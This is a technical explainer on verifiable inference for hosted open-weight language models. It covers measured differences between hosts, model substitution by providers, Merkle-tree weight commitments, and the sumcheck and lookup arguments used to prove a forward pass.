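# Verifiable inference of open-weight language models as a tool for auditing deployed model behaviour

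## What an auditor of a hosted model cannot see

Verifiable inference is a set of techniques that let a company running a language model attach evidence to a reply, so that others can check which model produced it. ("Inference" means running a trained model.) The techniques matter because most users of a large model don't run it themselves. They send a prompt to an API, an interface for programs, and get text back.

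Hosting is common even for open-weight models, whose weights anyone can download. The weights, or parameters, are the billions of numbers set during training. In *When Is the Same Model Not the Same Service?*, Li, He and colleagues (2026) looked at 29 companies that offered hosted models in the last quarter of 2025 and found that 23 of them offered DeepSeek-V3/R1, an open-weight model.

Suppose an auditor has downloaded the reference checkpoint (the released weights) of an open-weight model and spent a month testing it, for example on how often it helps with dangerous requests or how it answers medical questions. A company, the provider, runs a model of that name and offers it through an API. The auditor would like to say that the test results hold for the provider's customers, and wants to check the provider's claim to be running that model without having to trust the provider.

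The API returns text and, at some providers, the probabilities of a few words. Solberg (2026), in *Sable*, lists what a client cannot tell from the text: which model wrote it, whether the provider compressed the weights more than advertised, whether the answer stopped early, and whether the provider sampled with the randomness it had promised. The name in the catalogue does not help much. As Li and colleagues point out, a provider can claim to serve some member of a model family, a named variant such as the instruction-tuned release, or one exact checkpoint. Catalogues do not distinguish between these claims, but the auditor's month of tests applies to the exact checkpoint.

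### From the file of weights to the reply

The provider loads the checkpoint into an inference engine, a program such as the open-source vLLM that schedules requests and runs the model on graphics processors. When a request arrives, the engine writes the conversation out as one string using a chat template, a small script released with the model that marks where the user's turn ends and the model's turn begins. The provider may add its own system prompt, a standing instruction, at the start. A tokenizer then splits the string into tokens, which are words or pieces of words from a fixed vocabulary.

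The model uses these tokens to compute a score, called a logit, for every token in the vocabulary. A higher logit means a likelier next token. Greedy decoding always takes the token with the highest logit. Sampling chooses at random, picking token i with probability exp(ℓᵢ/T) / Σⱼ exp(ℓⱼ/T), where ℓᵢ is the token's logit, T is the temperature, and the sum runs over the vocabulary. Raising the temperature spreads the probability more evenly across tokens, while a low temperature makes sampling close to greedy decoding. Many providers also exclude unlikely tokens before sampling, or lower the logits of tokens already in the reply. The engine appends the chosen token and runs the model again, repeating until the model produces a stop marker or the reply reaches a length limit. Software then converts the tokens back into text and extracts any tool calls, which are structured requests to run an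 outside program.

The most obvious thing that can change on this path is the model. Cai, Shi and colleagues (2025), in *Are You Getting What You Pay For?*, use the term model substitution for cases where the provider advertises and bills for one model but answers with another. The substitute may be a smaller model from the same family (8 billion parameters instead of 70 billion), a fine-tuned variant, or a model from another family. The motive may be money, or only that the right machines are busy. To avoid detection, a provider can send just a fraction of requests to the substitute, a practice that *API-TAIL* (2026) describes as "invisible in any single response". It can also try to recognise audit questions, for instance by matching them against known benchmarks, and send those to the real model, which is a particular problem for an auditor with a fixed test set.

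Cai and colleagues also count coarser quantization as a substitution. Quantization stores each weight in fewer bits by rounding it to a grid. With a grid step of 0.25, a weight of 0.37 becomes 0.25, and the file stores only the integer 1 and the step size. Seventy billion weights take up 140 gigabytes at 16 bits each and 35 gigabytes at 4 bits, so the 4-bit version needs much less hardware. Readers of the output will rarely notice the change. When Cai and colleagues trained classifiers to distinguish the text of four models from that of their 8-bit versions, accuracy stayed between 48.7% and 51.7%, no better than guessing. They add that quantization or fine-tuning might unintentionally change a model's safety or introduce biases, and these are what the auditor spent a month testing for.

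A provider can also run the right weights and still return something other than the model's response to the user's prompt. The provider can add to the prompt or cut the reply short, and an intruder on the server can alter the output tokens. The inference engine may also have a bug that the provider doesn't know about. *DiFR* (Karvonen, Reuter et al., 2025) describes a fault in Anthropic's inference service that kept the most likely tokens from being selected. Users who wrote in English sometimes got Thai or Chinese characters in reply, and the fault went undetected for weeks.

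### Measured differences between hosts

Moonshot AI, which develops the open-weight Kimi models, has tried to measure how far other hosts depart from its own API. It did so because, according to *K2-Vendor-Verifier Now Includes "Kimi K2 Thinking"* (2025), performance differed across vendors and nobody had an easy way to check. The K2 Vendor Verifier tests tool calls. According to EvalScope's *K2-Vendor-Verifier*, the tester sends Moonshot's prompts to a host and compares the tool calls, and how each reply ends, with the record from the official API.

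SourcePulse's *K2-Vendor-Verifier by MoonshotAI*, a second-hand summary of the project page, gives similarity scores for one Kimi K2 release over 4,000 requests. Moonshot's own faster endpoint (one model as offered to customers by one host) scored 99.3%, NovitaAI 92.9%, Groq 89.4%, Nebius 70.5%, and Chutes and AtlasCloud about 49% each. The score is based on a distance between total counts, so 49% does not mean that half the replies matched. Moonshot also competes with the hosts it grades, but the result for its faster endpoint shows how little the score changes when one company runs both services.

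A check on format alone would miss some differences between hosts. For Kimi K2 Thinking, Moonshot AI's *K2 Vendor Verifier* results of 15 November 2025 list 1,958 tool calls on the official API and 1,703 at the host Fireworks, about 13% fewer. All the calls were well-formed. Sampling noise explains part of the gap, though Moonshot's faster endpoint made 1,984 calls, close to the official API's count.

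Moonshot released a broader successor, the Kimi Vendor Verifier, along with its K2.6 model. Kimi's *Rebuilding the "Chain of Trust"* calls the difference between third-party and official APIs "widespread" and says that misused decoding settings caused a significant portion of the odd benchmark scores users had reported. The new tool first checks that a host enforces the right temperature and cut-off, then tests it on reading text in images, visual reasoning, long mathematical answers, tool calls and programming. The post gives scores only for the official API (such as 98.4 on the AIME 2025 mathematics competition) and promises a public leaderboard of vendors. A full run took about 15 hours on two eight-processor servers, a heavy burden for a customer.

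A host can run the right weights and still produce very different behaviour from the developer's API. vLLM's *Chasing 100% Accuracy* reports that the released Kimi K2 file produced 218 valid tool calls on vLLM, compared with 1,286 on Moonshot's API. The engine had dropped a setting of the chat template, so the prompt ended without the marker that opens the model's turn, and the model carried on in plain text. Empty messages in the conversation history also turned into stray code in the prompt, and a parser rejected tool calls whose identifiers had a slightly unusual form. After repairs to the template, the count rose to about 1,000. Part of the remaining gap came from processing that Moonshot's own service adds to the released weights. It restricts the model to the tools that the request declares, and it tidies the identifiers in the history before the model sees them.

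Artificial Analysis, a benchmarking firm, found a similar spread for gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight model from OpenAI. Willison (2025), in *Open weight LLMs exhibit inconsistent performance across providers*, reproduces its scores on AIME 2025. Six hosts reached a median of 93.3%, Microsoft's Azure reached 80.0%, and CompactifAI, which sells compressed models, reached 36.7%. Azure's engineers found that an old version of vLLM had ignored the customer's setting for how long the model should reason. They fixed it, and within days Azure also reached 93.3%, so a measurement of a host holds only for the day it was taken.

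*Token Arena* (Gao, Wang and Yu, 2026) gives figures on quantization from 19 endpoints that served gpt-oss-120b. The six that used an 8-bit format averaged 9 points lower on AIME 2025 than the 13 reference endpoints. The finding that the 8-bit endpoints scored lower is probably more reliable than the size of the gap. The paper gives the widest gap on that test as 12.5 points in one place and 9.5 in another, and its scores run from 41.5 to 51.0, far below those Artificial Analysis reports for the same model.

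In the summer of 2024, Gao, Liang and Guestrin (2024, *Model Equality Testing*) compared whole distributions of output from 31 commercial endpoints for four Llama models with those from Meta's released weights, and found that 11 endpoints differed. Such differences can arise without dishonesty. Karvonen and colleagues compared five public hosts of Llama 3.1 8B with a local copy, and three diverged more than the other two. Two of those three, Cerebras and DeepInfra, used an older chat template with an older system prompt, which probably accounts for much of the divergence.

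*API-TAIL* has the newest evidence of this kind, on hosts of Qwen3.8-27B and Gemma-4-31B-it. It classed 26 endpoints as plain and set 10 apart because they used 4-bit weights, documented a system prompt of their own, or ignored the requested temperature. An earlier study by the same group found that one model developer's own endpoint applied a penalty on repeated tokens. All of these practices change what customers read without substituting the model. The evidence leaves little doubt that hosts of the same open weights differ, sometimes greatly. It does not show how often anyone swaps the model on purpose, because a bug, a template and a swap can all look alike from outside.

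### What holding the weights allows

An auditor of an open-weight model can hold the same weights file as the provider, which an outside auditor of a closed model cannot. The natural check is to rerun the prompt and compare the outputs.

If an auditor reruns a model and gets a different output, the mismatch proves little by itself. Engines normally compute in floating-point numbers, which keep a fixed number of significant digits and round after every step, so the result can depend on the order of the steps. With three significant digits, (1000 + 4) + 4 gives 1000, since each 4 is lost in rounding, while 1000 + (4 + 4) gives 1010. The order of additions inside an engine changes with the hardware and with how many other requests it is handling. The effect on a logit is usually tiny, but when two tokens are nearly tied it can change which one the engine picks, and every later token depends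 on that choice. Karvonen and colleagues cite an experiment in which 1,000 greedy runs of one input, through one engine with one Qwen model, gave 80 different outputs.

Integer arithmetic avoids this problem because whole numbers add up to the same total in any order, provided the total fits in the space reserved for it. An integer model, a version of the model in which every step is exact integer arithmetic, therefore gives the same output for the same input on any machine. It differs slightly from the served model, which is what the provider's engine computes.

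The auditor also needs a way to identify the exact weights in question. Cryptographers use a hash for this, a function that turns a file of any size into a short string, such that nobody can feasibly find two files with the same string. A commitment is a short published value that fixes some data in advance, in this case one exact set of weights, so the provider cannot later claim that it meant a different set. When the weights are closed, a commitment can show that the provider keeps using the same model, but an outsider cannot tell which model that is. Open weights let the auditor recompute the commitment. In Solberg's system, Sable, it is a hash that anyone can derive from the public checkpoint.

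A proof connects the committed weights to a particular reply, which a commitment alone does not do. The proof is data that the provider computes and the auditor checks by a fixed procedure, and it supports one exact claim, called the statement. For a commitment C, a prompt x, output tokens y and decoding rules d, the statement is roughly that weights W exist which match C, and that the integer model with weights W, run on x under rules d, outputs y. The proof system has soundness if a provider, however it cheats, has only a negligible probability of getting a false statement accepted. It has zero knowledge if the proof reveals nothing beyond the truth of the statement.

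Zero knowledge lets a company prove things about weights it keeps secret. It matters less for weights that are already public, and Sable does not provide it. Help Net Security's *Anthropic open-sources FlashProve, its provable inference prototype for MoE models* describes FlashProve, a prototype from Anthropic and academic partners that does provide it. Statistical tests on returned text and trusted hardware can also supply evidence, of a weaker or different kind.

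An auditor with a month of test results still needs to know whether the tested model, with exactly the same weights, also answered the customers. If it did, the auditor needs to know what can be inferred about the service's behaviour, since the tests ran on one machine with one template and one set of decoding rules, and the customers may have had others.

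## Tying replies to a published weight commitment

A weight commitment is short enough to print on a web page, and it still fixes tens of billions of numbers.

A single hash of the whole weights file would be enough to commit to the weights, but the auditor would have to rehash the entire file to check even one weight against it, and a proof requires many checks of small samples of the weights. According to Solberg, Sable and FlashProve both build their commitments with a Merkle tree, which combines hashes so that anyone can check a small piece on its own.

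### From blocks to a root

To build the tree, the provider cuts the weights into blocks and hashes each block. It then joins the hashes in pairs, hashes each pair, and repeats this until only one hash, the root, remains.

This example uses eight weights in four blocks: (3, 1), (4, 1), (5, 9) and (2, 6). The toy hash H(a, b) is the last two digits of 31a + 17b. For the block (5, 9), 31·5 + 17·9 = 308, so the hash is 08, written as 8. The table lists every hash in the tree for these weights, and again after the 9 in the third block is changed to an 8.

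| Hash | Input | Original weights | After the change |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| h₁ | first block, (3, 1) | 10 | 10 |
| h₂ | second block, (4, 1) | 41 | 41 |
| h₃ | third block, (5, 9), then (5, 8) | 8 | 91 |
| h₄ | fourth block, (2, 6) | 64 | 64 |
| h₁₂ | h₁ and h₂ | 7 | 7 |
| h₃₄ | h₃ and h₄ | 36 | 9 |
| root | h₁₂ and h₃₄ | 29 | 70 |

Changing one weight altered the hash of its block, the hash above that, and the root. The other hashes in the tree did not change.

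Suppose an auditor knows only the root, 29, and wants to see the third block. The provider sends the block (5, 9) and two hashes, h₄ = 64 and h₁₂ = 7. The auditor hashes the block to get 8, combines 8 with 64 to get 36, and combines 7 with 36 to get 29, which matches the root. Cryptographers call this opening the block against the root. If the provider had sent (5, 8) instead, the auditor would have computed 70, which does not match.

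The toy hash is easy to cheat. The block (22, −22) also hashes to 308, so a provider could open it in place of (5, 9) and the auditor would accept it. Real systems use hashes of 256 bits or more, which rule this out in practice. Solberg proves that anyone who can open one position of a Sable tree in two different ways has found two inputs with the same hash.

Openings stay small as the tree grows. A tree over 2²² blocks (about four million) has 22 levels, so an opening needs 22 hashes, or 704 bytes at 32 bytes each. Sable shortens this a little by using the 128 hashes at the seventh level in place of the root, so each opening can stop there. It builds such trees for every layer, for the embedding table at the model's input and for the output matrix, then uses SHA-256 to hash the seventh-level hashes from all the trees together. For Qwen2.5-32B, this produces a 32-byte commitment to about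 33 billion weights.

### Why proof systems encode the weights first

With a tree over the raw weights, a provider could commit to the right weights, then run its calculation with one block altered and probably go undetected, because a proof opens only a few random positions. Sable makes 153 random openings, which would hit one altered block among 2²² about once in 27,000 attempts.

Error-correcting codes, which are normally used to repair messages that have lost data, remove this weakness by spreading every weight across all the encoded data. Sable and FlashProve use Reed–Solomon codes, which treat a list of numbers as the coefficients of a polynomial and record the polynomial's value at more points than it has coefficients. For example, the weights 3 and 1 become the polynomial 3 + X, whose values at X = 0, 1, 2 and 3 are 3, 4, 5 and 6. If the second weight changes from 1 to 2, the polynomial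 becomes 3 + 2X and three of the four values change, giving 3, 5, 7 and 9. In general, two different polynomials with n coefficients agree at no more than n − 1 points, so if the code records 2n points, any change to the weights changes more than half of the recorded values.

Sable encodes the weights in columns of up to 2²³ (about 8.4 million) and records twice as many symbols for each column. It works with remainders modulo a 31-bit prime to keep the numbers small. Each block of the tree holds four neighbouring positions from every column of the same length. A random opening now has a better than even chance of landing on a difference, so 153 openings will almost certainly find one. Solberg's bound also covers data that is close to a proper encoding without being one, and puts the chance of escaping detection at about 1 in 2⁷³ per attempt. A computational puzzle makes each attempt require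 a lot of computation.

### Publishing the conversion and the constants

Sable commits to integer weights that a conversion program derives from the model's 16-bit release, not to the downloadable file itself. The program applies a random rotation to the weight matrices, which helps with extreme values inside the model, and rounds every weight to an integer between −127 and 127, with a power-of-two scale for each column or matrix. Further scales come from calibration, which runs the model on sample text to measure how large its intermediate values get. For one function, Sable sets the permitted range 25% above the largest input seen.

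A Sable proof concerns only the resulting integer model. The released checkpoint, Solberg writes, "plays no role in it", so only the conversion program links the checkpoint to the integer model. Somebody therefore has to publish that program with the rotation and calibration fixed, and it has to produce the same integers on every machine. Solberg describes the program as deterministic. If it rounded a single weight to 41 on one processor and 42 on another, the two commitments would look unrelated, and the auditor could not tell from them that the difference was harmless.

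The model also depends on the scales that convert the stored integers into weights. Doubling the scale doubles every weight the integers represent, so a provider free to choose the scales could change the model's replies without changing the weight commitment. The lookup tables carry the same risk, because an integer model reads functions such as the exponential from them, and whoever writes a table determines the function.

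Sable covers all of this with a second published value, the circuit digest, which is a hash over the model's configuration, every scale, every shift (the division by a power of two that follows a sum), every bias and the contents of every table. The attention-layer biases in Qwen2.5-32B are also trained, so the digest covers some trained parameters that the weight commitment does not. So that everyone derives the same tables, Solberg rounds each entry to the nearest integer and recomputes any entry near a rounding boundary to 60 digits.

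These constants can affect the model's behaviour. Better scales in the attention layers raised the integer model's score on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, by 3 points with the Qwen3-30B-A3B checkpoint unchanged. An auditor who checked the weight commitment but ignored the circuit digest could not tell which version had produced a reply. In *FlashProve-Next*, Song (2026) proposes a single identifier that covers still more, including the tokenizer, the number formats, any hidden system prompt and the sampling rule.

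### Who vouches for the published values

An auditor learns very little from a commitment supplied by the provider under audit. The provider could fine-tune the model or compress it to 4 bits, then commit to the result under the reference model's name. Every proof would still be valid, because the replies do come from the committed weights and the proof does not cover the name. If the provider also supplies the circuit digest, it can choose the tables too.

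FlashProve also requires customers to get the model's identifier from a trusted party that vouches for it, as Ticong points out in *Anthropic Wants to Prove Which AI Model Is Actually Answering You*.

Solberg proposes a registry that publishes the weight commitment and the circuit digest together with the model's release. The developer is the obvious party to run it, but for an open-weight model it hardly matters who does, because anyone can check the entries. They can download the checkpoint, run the published conversion, encode and hash the result, and compare it with the published commitment. An auditor who has tested a checkpoint can compute the commitment from that same file without using the registry. A hash of the files on the provider's disk is no substitute for the commitment, since it does not show which weights the engine used for a reply.

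Sable commits to the weights once for each combination of model and shape, where shape means the number and length of the sequences a proof covers. A registry would therefore need an entry for each shape a provider wants to prove.

Recomputing the commitment also requires the auditor to know exactly which release the tests covered. According to Infobae's *Anthropic creó un sistema que permite comprobar qué modelo de IA escribió* (2026), Anthropic tried FlashProve on a 4-bit version of Llama 4 Maverick published by a third party, not on Meta's own file. Test results for Meta's original weights would not automatically apply to replies with a proof for the 4-bit version, even though both models have the same name. The auditor has to test the version that the commitment fixes, which for a system like Sable is the integer model.

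### How often a provider can reuse a commitment

A provider commits to the encoded weights once and then opens parts of them in every proof. This is harmless for open weights, and Sable's commitment can be used for any number of proofs.

If the weights were secret, repeated proofs would expose them, because the error-correcting code lets an observer recover a whole column from half of its symbols. Two points determine a line, so anyone who has seen the symbols 4 at X = 1 and 6 at X = 3 can work out the polynomial 3 + X and read off both weights. In the same way, any 2²³ of the 2²⁴ symbols of a full-length Sable column determine all of its weights. Each proof reveals 153 random blocks out of 2²², so after T proofs an observer has seen an expected share of 1 − exp(−153T/2²²). That share reaches one half at T = 2²² · ln 2 / 153, or about 19,000 proofs. At the 92.5 seconds that Solberg reports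 for a proof of 4,096 tokens, a single graphics processor would produce enough proofs to reveal the whole model in about three weeks.

A provider that serves an open-weight model loses nothing if an observer obtains the weights, since the observer could have downloaded them anyway. But many companies fine-tune an open model and keep the resulting weights private. Like a closed-weight provider, such a company would end up publishing its weights if it used Sable as built.

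FlashProve avoids the leak with a hiding commitment, which mixes random values into the encoded weights. In the small example, the provider picks a random number r and encodes 3 + X + rX² instead of 3 + X. The symbol at X = 1 is now 4 + r, which could have come from any pair of weights. The symbol at X = 2 is 5 + 4r, and an observer who has both symbols can cancel r and learn something about the weights. Adding more random terms lets the provider safely open more symbols, but the number is still limited.

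FlashProve's commitment has a limit, probably for this reason. Solberg gives a maximum of 688,127 batches. At 24 requests per batch, that is about 16.5 million requests, which agrees with the roughly 16 million reported by Help Net Security. After that many requests, the provider has to repeat the commitment step, which takes about 39 minutes. The client's copy of the commitment is 6.5 MB, much larger than a single hash.

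How soon a provider reaches the limit depends on how much it proves. At FlashProve's 110 tokens per second and 1,024 tokens per request, one H100 processor would take almost five years to reach it, and a thousand would take under two days. Even then, the 39 minutes of work is a smaller problem than having a new commitment. Fresh random values make the new commitment look unrelated to the old one, so an outsider cannot tell whether the weights are still the same. If the weights are open, the provider can also publish the random values so that anyone can recompute the commitment, but if they are closed, someone has to vouch for the new commitment again.

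Song claims a hiding commitment that never needs renewal, because the provider checks the opened symbols inside the proof instead of handing them over. The proposal is unreviewed and comes from a single researcher. According to the abstract, the formal zero-knowledge argument for the newer version of the prover is still open. In the live test on a 30-billion-parameter model, the weights being checked were treated as public.

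### What a commitment leaves open when the weights are closed

A commitment to closed weights is still useful to an auditor. If every reply in a month of testing came with a valid proof against a commitment C, and a customer's reply also has a valid proof against C, then the same weights produced all of these replies. The auditor can establish this without seeing the weights.

The proof does not show that the committed weights are those of the advertised model. The provider chose the weights and computed the commitment, and the proof does not compare them with a model that anyone outside has examined. The public has to take the provider's word for how the model was trained and whether it is the one in the company's published safety report. Someone with access to the weights, such as an evaluator under a confidentiality agreement, could compute the commitment and vouch for it, but the public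 would then have to trust that evaluator.

Keeping the weights secret also weakens the proof. Solberg's soundness theorem assumes that the committed integers lie between −127 and 127. Larger integers could push a sum past the prime that Sable uses for its arithmetic, and a wrong result might then pass as correct. If the weights are open, an auditor confirms the range while recomputing the commitment. With closed weights, the commitment was computed by the provider, the party under suspicion, so the provider would have to supply a separate proof of the range. Solberg estimates that this proof would take little computation, with one extra check per weight for each release, but has not built it.

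*Hollow-LLM Attack* (Gong, Liu and Li, 2026) showed that a provider with private weights can produce valid proofs for a large advertised model while doing only the work of a much smaller one. The attack works only if the provider can choose what it commits to. With open weights it can't, because the auditor derives the commitment from the public checkpoint. A proof made with any other weights then fails. In Sable it fails early, because the verifier compares the weight commitment before running the computationally heavy checks. Gong and colleagues therefore exclude services with public weights from the scope of their attack.

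## How a model's forward pass is proved

After committing to the weights, the provider still has to show that running the model with them on the prompt produces the reply. An auditor of an open-weight model could rerun the integer model and compare the outputs, but that takes the same hardware and computation as serving it. A proof lets the auditor check the run without repeating it or holding the weights.

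Engineers call one run of a model over a sequence of tokens a forward pass. It begins with the embedding table, which turns each token into a row of numbers (5,120 of them in Qwen2.5-32B). Each of the model's 64 layers then updates every row in two stages. Attention mixes in information from earlier tokens. It computes a query, a key and a value for each token, and the match between one token's query and another's key determines how much of that other token's value to add. A multilayer perceptron (MLP) then processes each row on its own. These are the steps of one layer in the integer model that Solberg defines for Sable:

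| Step | Kind of operation |
| --- | --- |
| Scale each row to a standard size | non-linear |
| Compute queries, keys and values from the rows | matrix product with weights |
| Rotate queries and keys according to position | fixed multiplications, then rounding |
| Score every query against earlier keys | matrix product |
| Turn the scores into proportions (softmax) | non-linear |
| Add up the values in those proportions | matrix product |
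| Project the result and add it to the row | matrix product with weights |
| Scale each row again | non-linear |
| Widen each row to 27,648 numbers, twice | two matrix products with weights |
| Apply the SiLU function to one copy and multiply by the other | non-linear |
| Project back to 5,120 numbers and add to the row | matrix product with weights |

The integer model also rounds after the products to keep the numbers small. Yang, Ren and colleagues (2026) build their whole system in *OpenLLM* from separate proofs for each operation, which they combine to suit the model's architecture.

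### Testing a matrix product with a random vector

Suppose A = [[1, 2], [3, 4]] and B = [[5, 6], [7, 8]], and the provider claims that their product is C = [[19, 22], [43, 50]]. The auditor can check this without multiplying A by B. It picks a vector r, say (1, 10), and compares A(Br) with Cr. Here Br = (65, 87), so A(Br) = (239, 543), and Cr is also (239, 543). If the provider had written 51 in place of 50, Cr would have been (239, 553).

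The provider must fix C before it learns r. If it knew r first, it could change the first row of C from (19, 22) to (29, 21), and the test would still give 29 + 210 = 239. With r = (1, t), these errors of 10 and −1 change the result by 10 − t, which is zero only when t = 10. For a matrix with n columns, the auditor can use r = (1, t, t², …, tⁿ⁻¹). The errors in a wrong row then change the result by a polynomial in t with at most n − 1 roots, so if the auditor draws t at random from p possible values, a wrong C passes with probability at most (n − 1)/p.

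For 4,096 tokens, computing one of the widening products in the MLP takes about 580 billion multiplications, while checking it with the test's three matrix-vector products takes about 276 million. But the auditor still has to read all three matrices, and a Sable proof for 4,096 tokens involves about 83 billion intermediate values, so the auditor needs a test that leaves the matrices with the provider.

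### Sumcheck

The first step extends each matrix so that it has entries between and beyond its original ones. Number the rows and columns from 0. The rows of A are (1, 2) and (3, 4), and continuing the straight line through them gives a "row 2" of (5, 6). Continuing the columns of B in the same way gives a "column 3" of (8, 10). If C is AB, its extended entry at row 2, column 3 must equal 5·8 + 6·10 = 100, which it does. If the 50 in C were 51, the extended entry would be 106. For larger matrices, the row and column numbers are written as bits, and the same straight-line rule applies to each bit. The result is called the multilinear extension.

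So one random entry of the extended C tests the whole matrix, provided somebody can check the sum behind it. In a real layer that sum has thousands of terms. The sumcheck protocol, which Lund, Fortnow, Karloff and Nisan published in 1992, reduces a claim about a long sum to a claim about a single value. The claim has the form

Σ g(x₁, …, xₙ) = c, summed over all x₁, …, xₙ in {0, 1},

where g is a polynomial of degree at most d in each variable. In round j the provider sends a polynomial in one variable,

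gⱼ(X) = Σ g(r₁, …, rⱼ₋₁, X, xⱼ₊₁, …, xₙ), summed over the bits that remain.

The auditor checks that gⱼ(0) + gⱼ(1) equals the current claim, which is c in the first round and gⱼ₋₁(rⱼ₋₁) after that. It then replies with a random number rⱼ. After n rounds, only the claim g(r₁, …, rₙ) = v is left.

In the small example the sum has two terms, so one round is enough. The extended row of A is 5 + X and the extended column of B is 8 + 2X, so the provider sends (5 + X)(8 + 2X) = 40 + 18X + 2X². Its values at 0 and 1 are 40 and 60, which add up to 100. The auditor picks X = 4, where the polynomial equals 144. The auditor still has to check that the extended entry of A is 9 and the extended entry of B is 16, since 9·16 = 144.

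A provider that claims 106 has to send a different polynomial, such as 43 + 18X + 2X². At X = 4 this gives 147, but the true entries multiply to 144. The false polynomial and the true one agree at no more than d points, so the provider escapes detection in any one round with probability at most d/|F|, where |F| is the number of values the auditor draws from. Over n rounds the probability is at most nd/|F|.

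A sum of 5,120 terms, padded with zeros to 8,192, takes 13 rounds of degree 2. If the auditor drew its random numbers from the remainders modulo Sable's 31-bit prime, a false claim would survive about once in 80 million attempts, which is too often when a provider can try again. Sable therefore uses a larger field, in which each element consists of four such remainders. This field has about 2¹²⁴ elements, which reduces the chance that a false claim survives to about 1 in 2¹¹⁹.

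To prove each product, the provider condenses the matrices at the random point and then does a number of operations proportional to their size, far fewer than the multiplication took.

### Lookup tables for the non-linear steps

Sumcheck works on polynomials of low degree, but softmax, which turns scores sⱼ into proportions exp(sⱼ)/Σₖ exp(sₖ), is not one. Sable's integer model looks up the exponentials in a table instead. It subtracts each score from the largest score in the row and uses the difference to find the table entry.

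A toy table could store 1024·exp(−x/2), rounded, as 1024, 621, 377 and 228 for x = 0, 1, 2 and 3. The scores 7, 5 and 4 differ from the highest score by 0, 2 and 3, so the table gives 1024, 377 and 228. These add up to 1,629, so the proportions are about 63%, 23% and 14%. The real table has 2²³ entries. There are separate tables for the activation function SiLU, x/(1 + e⁻ˣ), for the reciprocals used in softmax division, and for the reciprocal square roots used to scale a row.

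The provider now has to show that every pair it used, such as (3, 228), is in the table. It can turn a pair (u, v) into one number u + βv for a random β, so the question becomes whether a long list of numbers a₁, …, a_N contains only table entries. Sable uses an argument called LogUp, which Haböck introduced in 2022. The provider commits to a count m(v) of how often it used each entry v, and the auditor draws a random Z and checks

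Σᵢ 1/(Z − aᵢ) = Σᵥ m(v)/(Z − v).

Suppose the provider looked up 2, 2 and 5. At Z = 7, the left side is 1/5 + 1/5 + 1/2 = 0.9, and the counts m(2) = 2 and m(5) = 1 give the same total on the right. If the provider had used 6, which is not in the table, in place of 5, the left side would be 1.4. A provider that already knew Z could make the right side match by claiming that it used 5 twice, since 2/5 + 2/2 = 1.4. At Z = 8, the same false counts fail, because the left side is 5/6 and the right side is 1. The provider therefore has to fix the counts before anyone draws Z. To add billions of fractions, the provider adds them in pairs, then adds the results in pairs, and so on, proving each level with a sumcheck.

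The table also helps check that the provider used the row's largest score as the maximum. If the provider's value were too small, some difference would be negative, and the table has no entries for negative numbers. Sable also requires the provider to name the key that produced the maximum, which is impossible if the value is too large, because no score in the row would match it.

Rounding needs only a check that a number lies in a range, which is another lookup. To round a sum a to the nearest multiple of 2ᵏ, the provider gives the quotient c and shows that

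0 ≤ a + 2ᵏ⁻¹ − 2ᵏc < 2ᵏ.

For a = 300 and k = 4, the quotient 19 gives 4, which lies between 0 and 15. A quotient of 18 would give 20 and a quotient of 20 would give −12, so only 19 passes.

Some steps also need polynomial relations. For example, when a value is too large for 8 bits, the integer model cuts it off at 127 or −127. The provider marks this with a flag o that must satisfy o³ − o = 0, so it can only be −1, 0 or 1. To avoid proving billions of such relations separately, the auditor gives each one a random weight, and the provider uses a sumcheck to prove that the weighted total is zero. If any relation fails, the total is almost certainly nonzero.

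### Relations that hold only modulo a prime

The rounding rule applies to integers, but the proof works with remainders modulo a prime p. A relation can hold modulo p without holding for the integers.

With p = 97, the check for rounding a = 30 to a multiple of 4 requires 30 + 2 − 4c to be between 0 and 3 modulo 97, where c is the quotient. The correct quotient, 8, gives 0. But 32 also passes, because it gives −96, which is the same as 1 modulo 97. The quotients 56 and 80 pass too. A second check that c is at most 16 in absolute value rules out all three false quotients, because the expression then stays between −32 and 96 and cannot wrap around to a permitted value.

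Solberg attaches such bounds to every relation in Sable and proves that the terms of each relation total less than p. A relation that holds modulo p then also holds over the integers. The margin is small because Sable's prime is 2,130,706,433, just under 2³¹, and the sums in an ordinary matrix product can approach 2²⁹. Earlier systems such as zkLLM avoid the problem by using primes larger than any intermediate value, but each multiplication then takes more computation than it does with numbers that fit in a machine word.

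It is easy to leave out a bound that the proof needs. One of Sable's scaling steps shifts a row's sum of squares left or right by an even number of bits until it lies between 2¹⁴ and 2¹⁶. For a sum of 130,050, the correct shift is 2 bits to the right. But 130,050·2¹⁴ equals p + 32,767, which is 32,767 modulo p, so without a further bound the provider could claim a shift of 14 bits to the left and a result of 32,767. The row's scale would then be wrong by a factor of about 255. In another step, the natural way to write a relation would have let the provider claim a wrong scale for any query or key in the Qwen3 models. Solberg built a forgery of this kind that changed every token generated by a small test model, but the finished system rejects it.

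Lookups have a wraparound problem of their own. If the provider uses the same false value a exactly p times, its fractions add up to p/(Z − a), which is zero modulo p, so the false value disappears from the sum. A proof for 16,384 tokens makes about 720 billion lookups, more than 300 times p. Sable splits them into 726 groups of at most 2³⁰, each with its own counts, so no group is large enough to contain the same false value p times.

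### Checking a whole reply in one pass

A proof can cover a whole reply with one run of the model, whereas generation needs one run for each new token. The provider puts the finished reply after the prompt and runs the model over the whole text. This gives the same logits as token-by-token generation because each position in these models can read only the tokens up to and including itself.

For a prompt of five tokens and a reply of three, the pass processes seven tokens, because the last reply token is never used as input. The logits at positions 5, 6 and 7 determine the three reply tokens. If the provider has replaced the second reply token, the check at position 6 fails, because the logits there depend only on the prompt and the first reply token, and so still favour the original token.

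With greedy decoding, the provider proves that the chosen token's logit is at least as high as every other token's, with ties going to the lower token ID. For Qwen2.5-32B, this requires comparing 152,064 logits for each reply token. With sampling, the provider proves that a random number derived from a fixed seed falls within the chosen token's share of the probabilities.

In *DeepProve*, Gailly, Hishon-Rezaizadeh and colleagues (2026) also prove that the finished sequence is correct instead of proving the process that generated it. They write that proving the process would require either a set of relations that grows with the square of the sequence length or a computationally demanding simulation of memory inside the proof.

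### From the last token back to the weights

In the small example, sumcheck left two claims unchecked: that an extended entry of A equals 9 and that one of B equals 16. In a layer, B is usually a weight matrix and A holds the output of an earlier step. The verifier checks the claim about B against the weight commitment and uses the claim about A as the starting point for checking the earlier step.

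Sable's provider therefore goes through the model twice. On the first pass, it runs the model forward, commits to each layer's intermediate values and counts the lookups. Z and β can be drawn only after this pass. On the second pass, the provider works backward from the choice of tokens. It reduces the comparisons between logits to a claim about the logits at one random point. A sumcheck turns this into one claim about the output matrix and another about the last layer's output rows. Within each layer, the provider reduces claims about the output to claims about the weights, the committed intermediate values and the layer's input, which is the previous layer's output.

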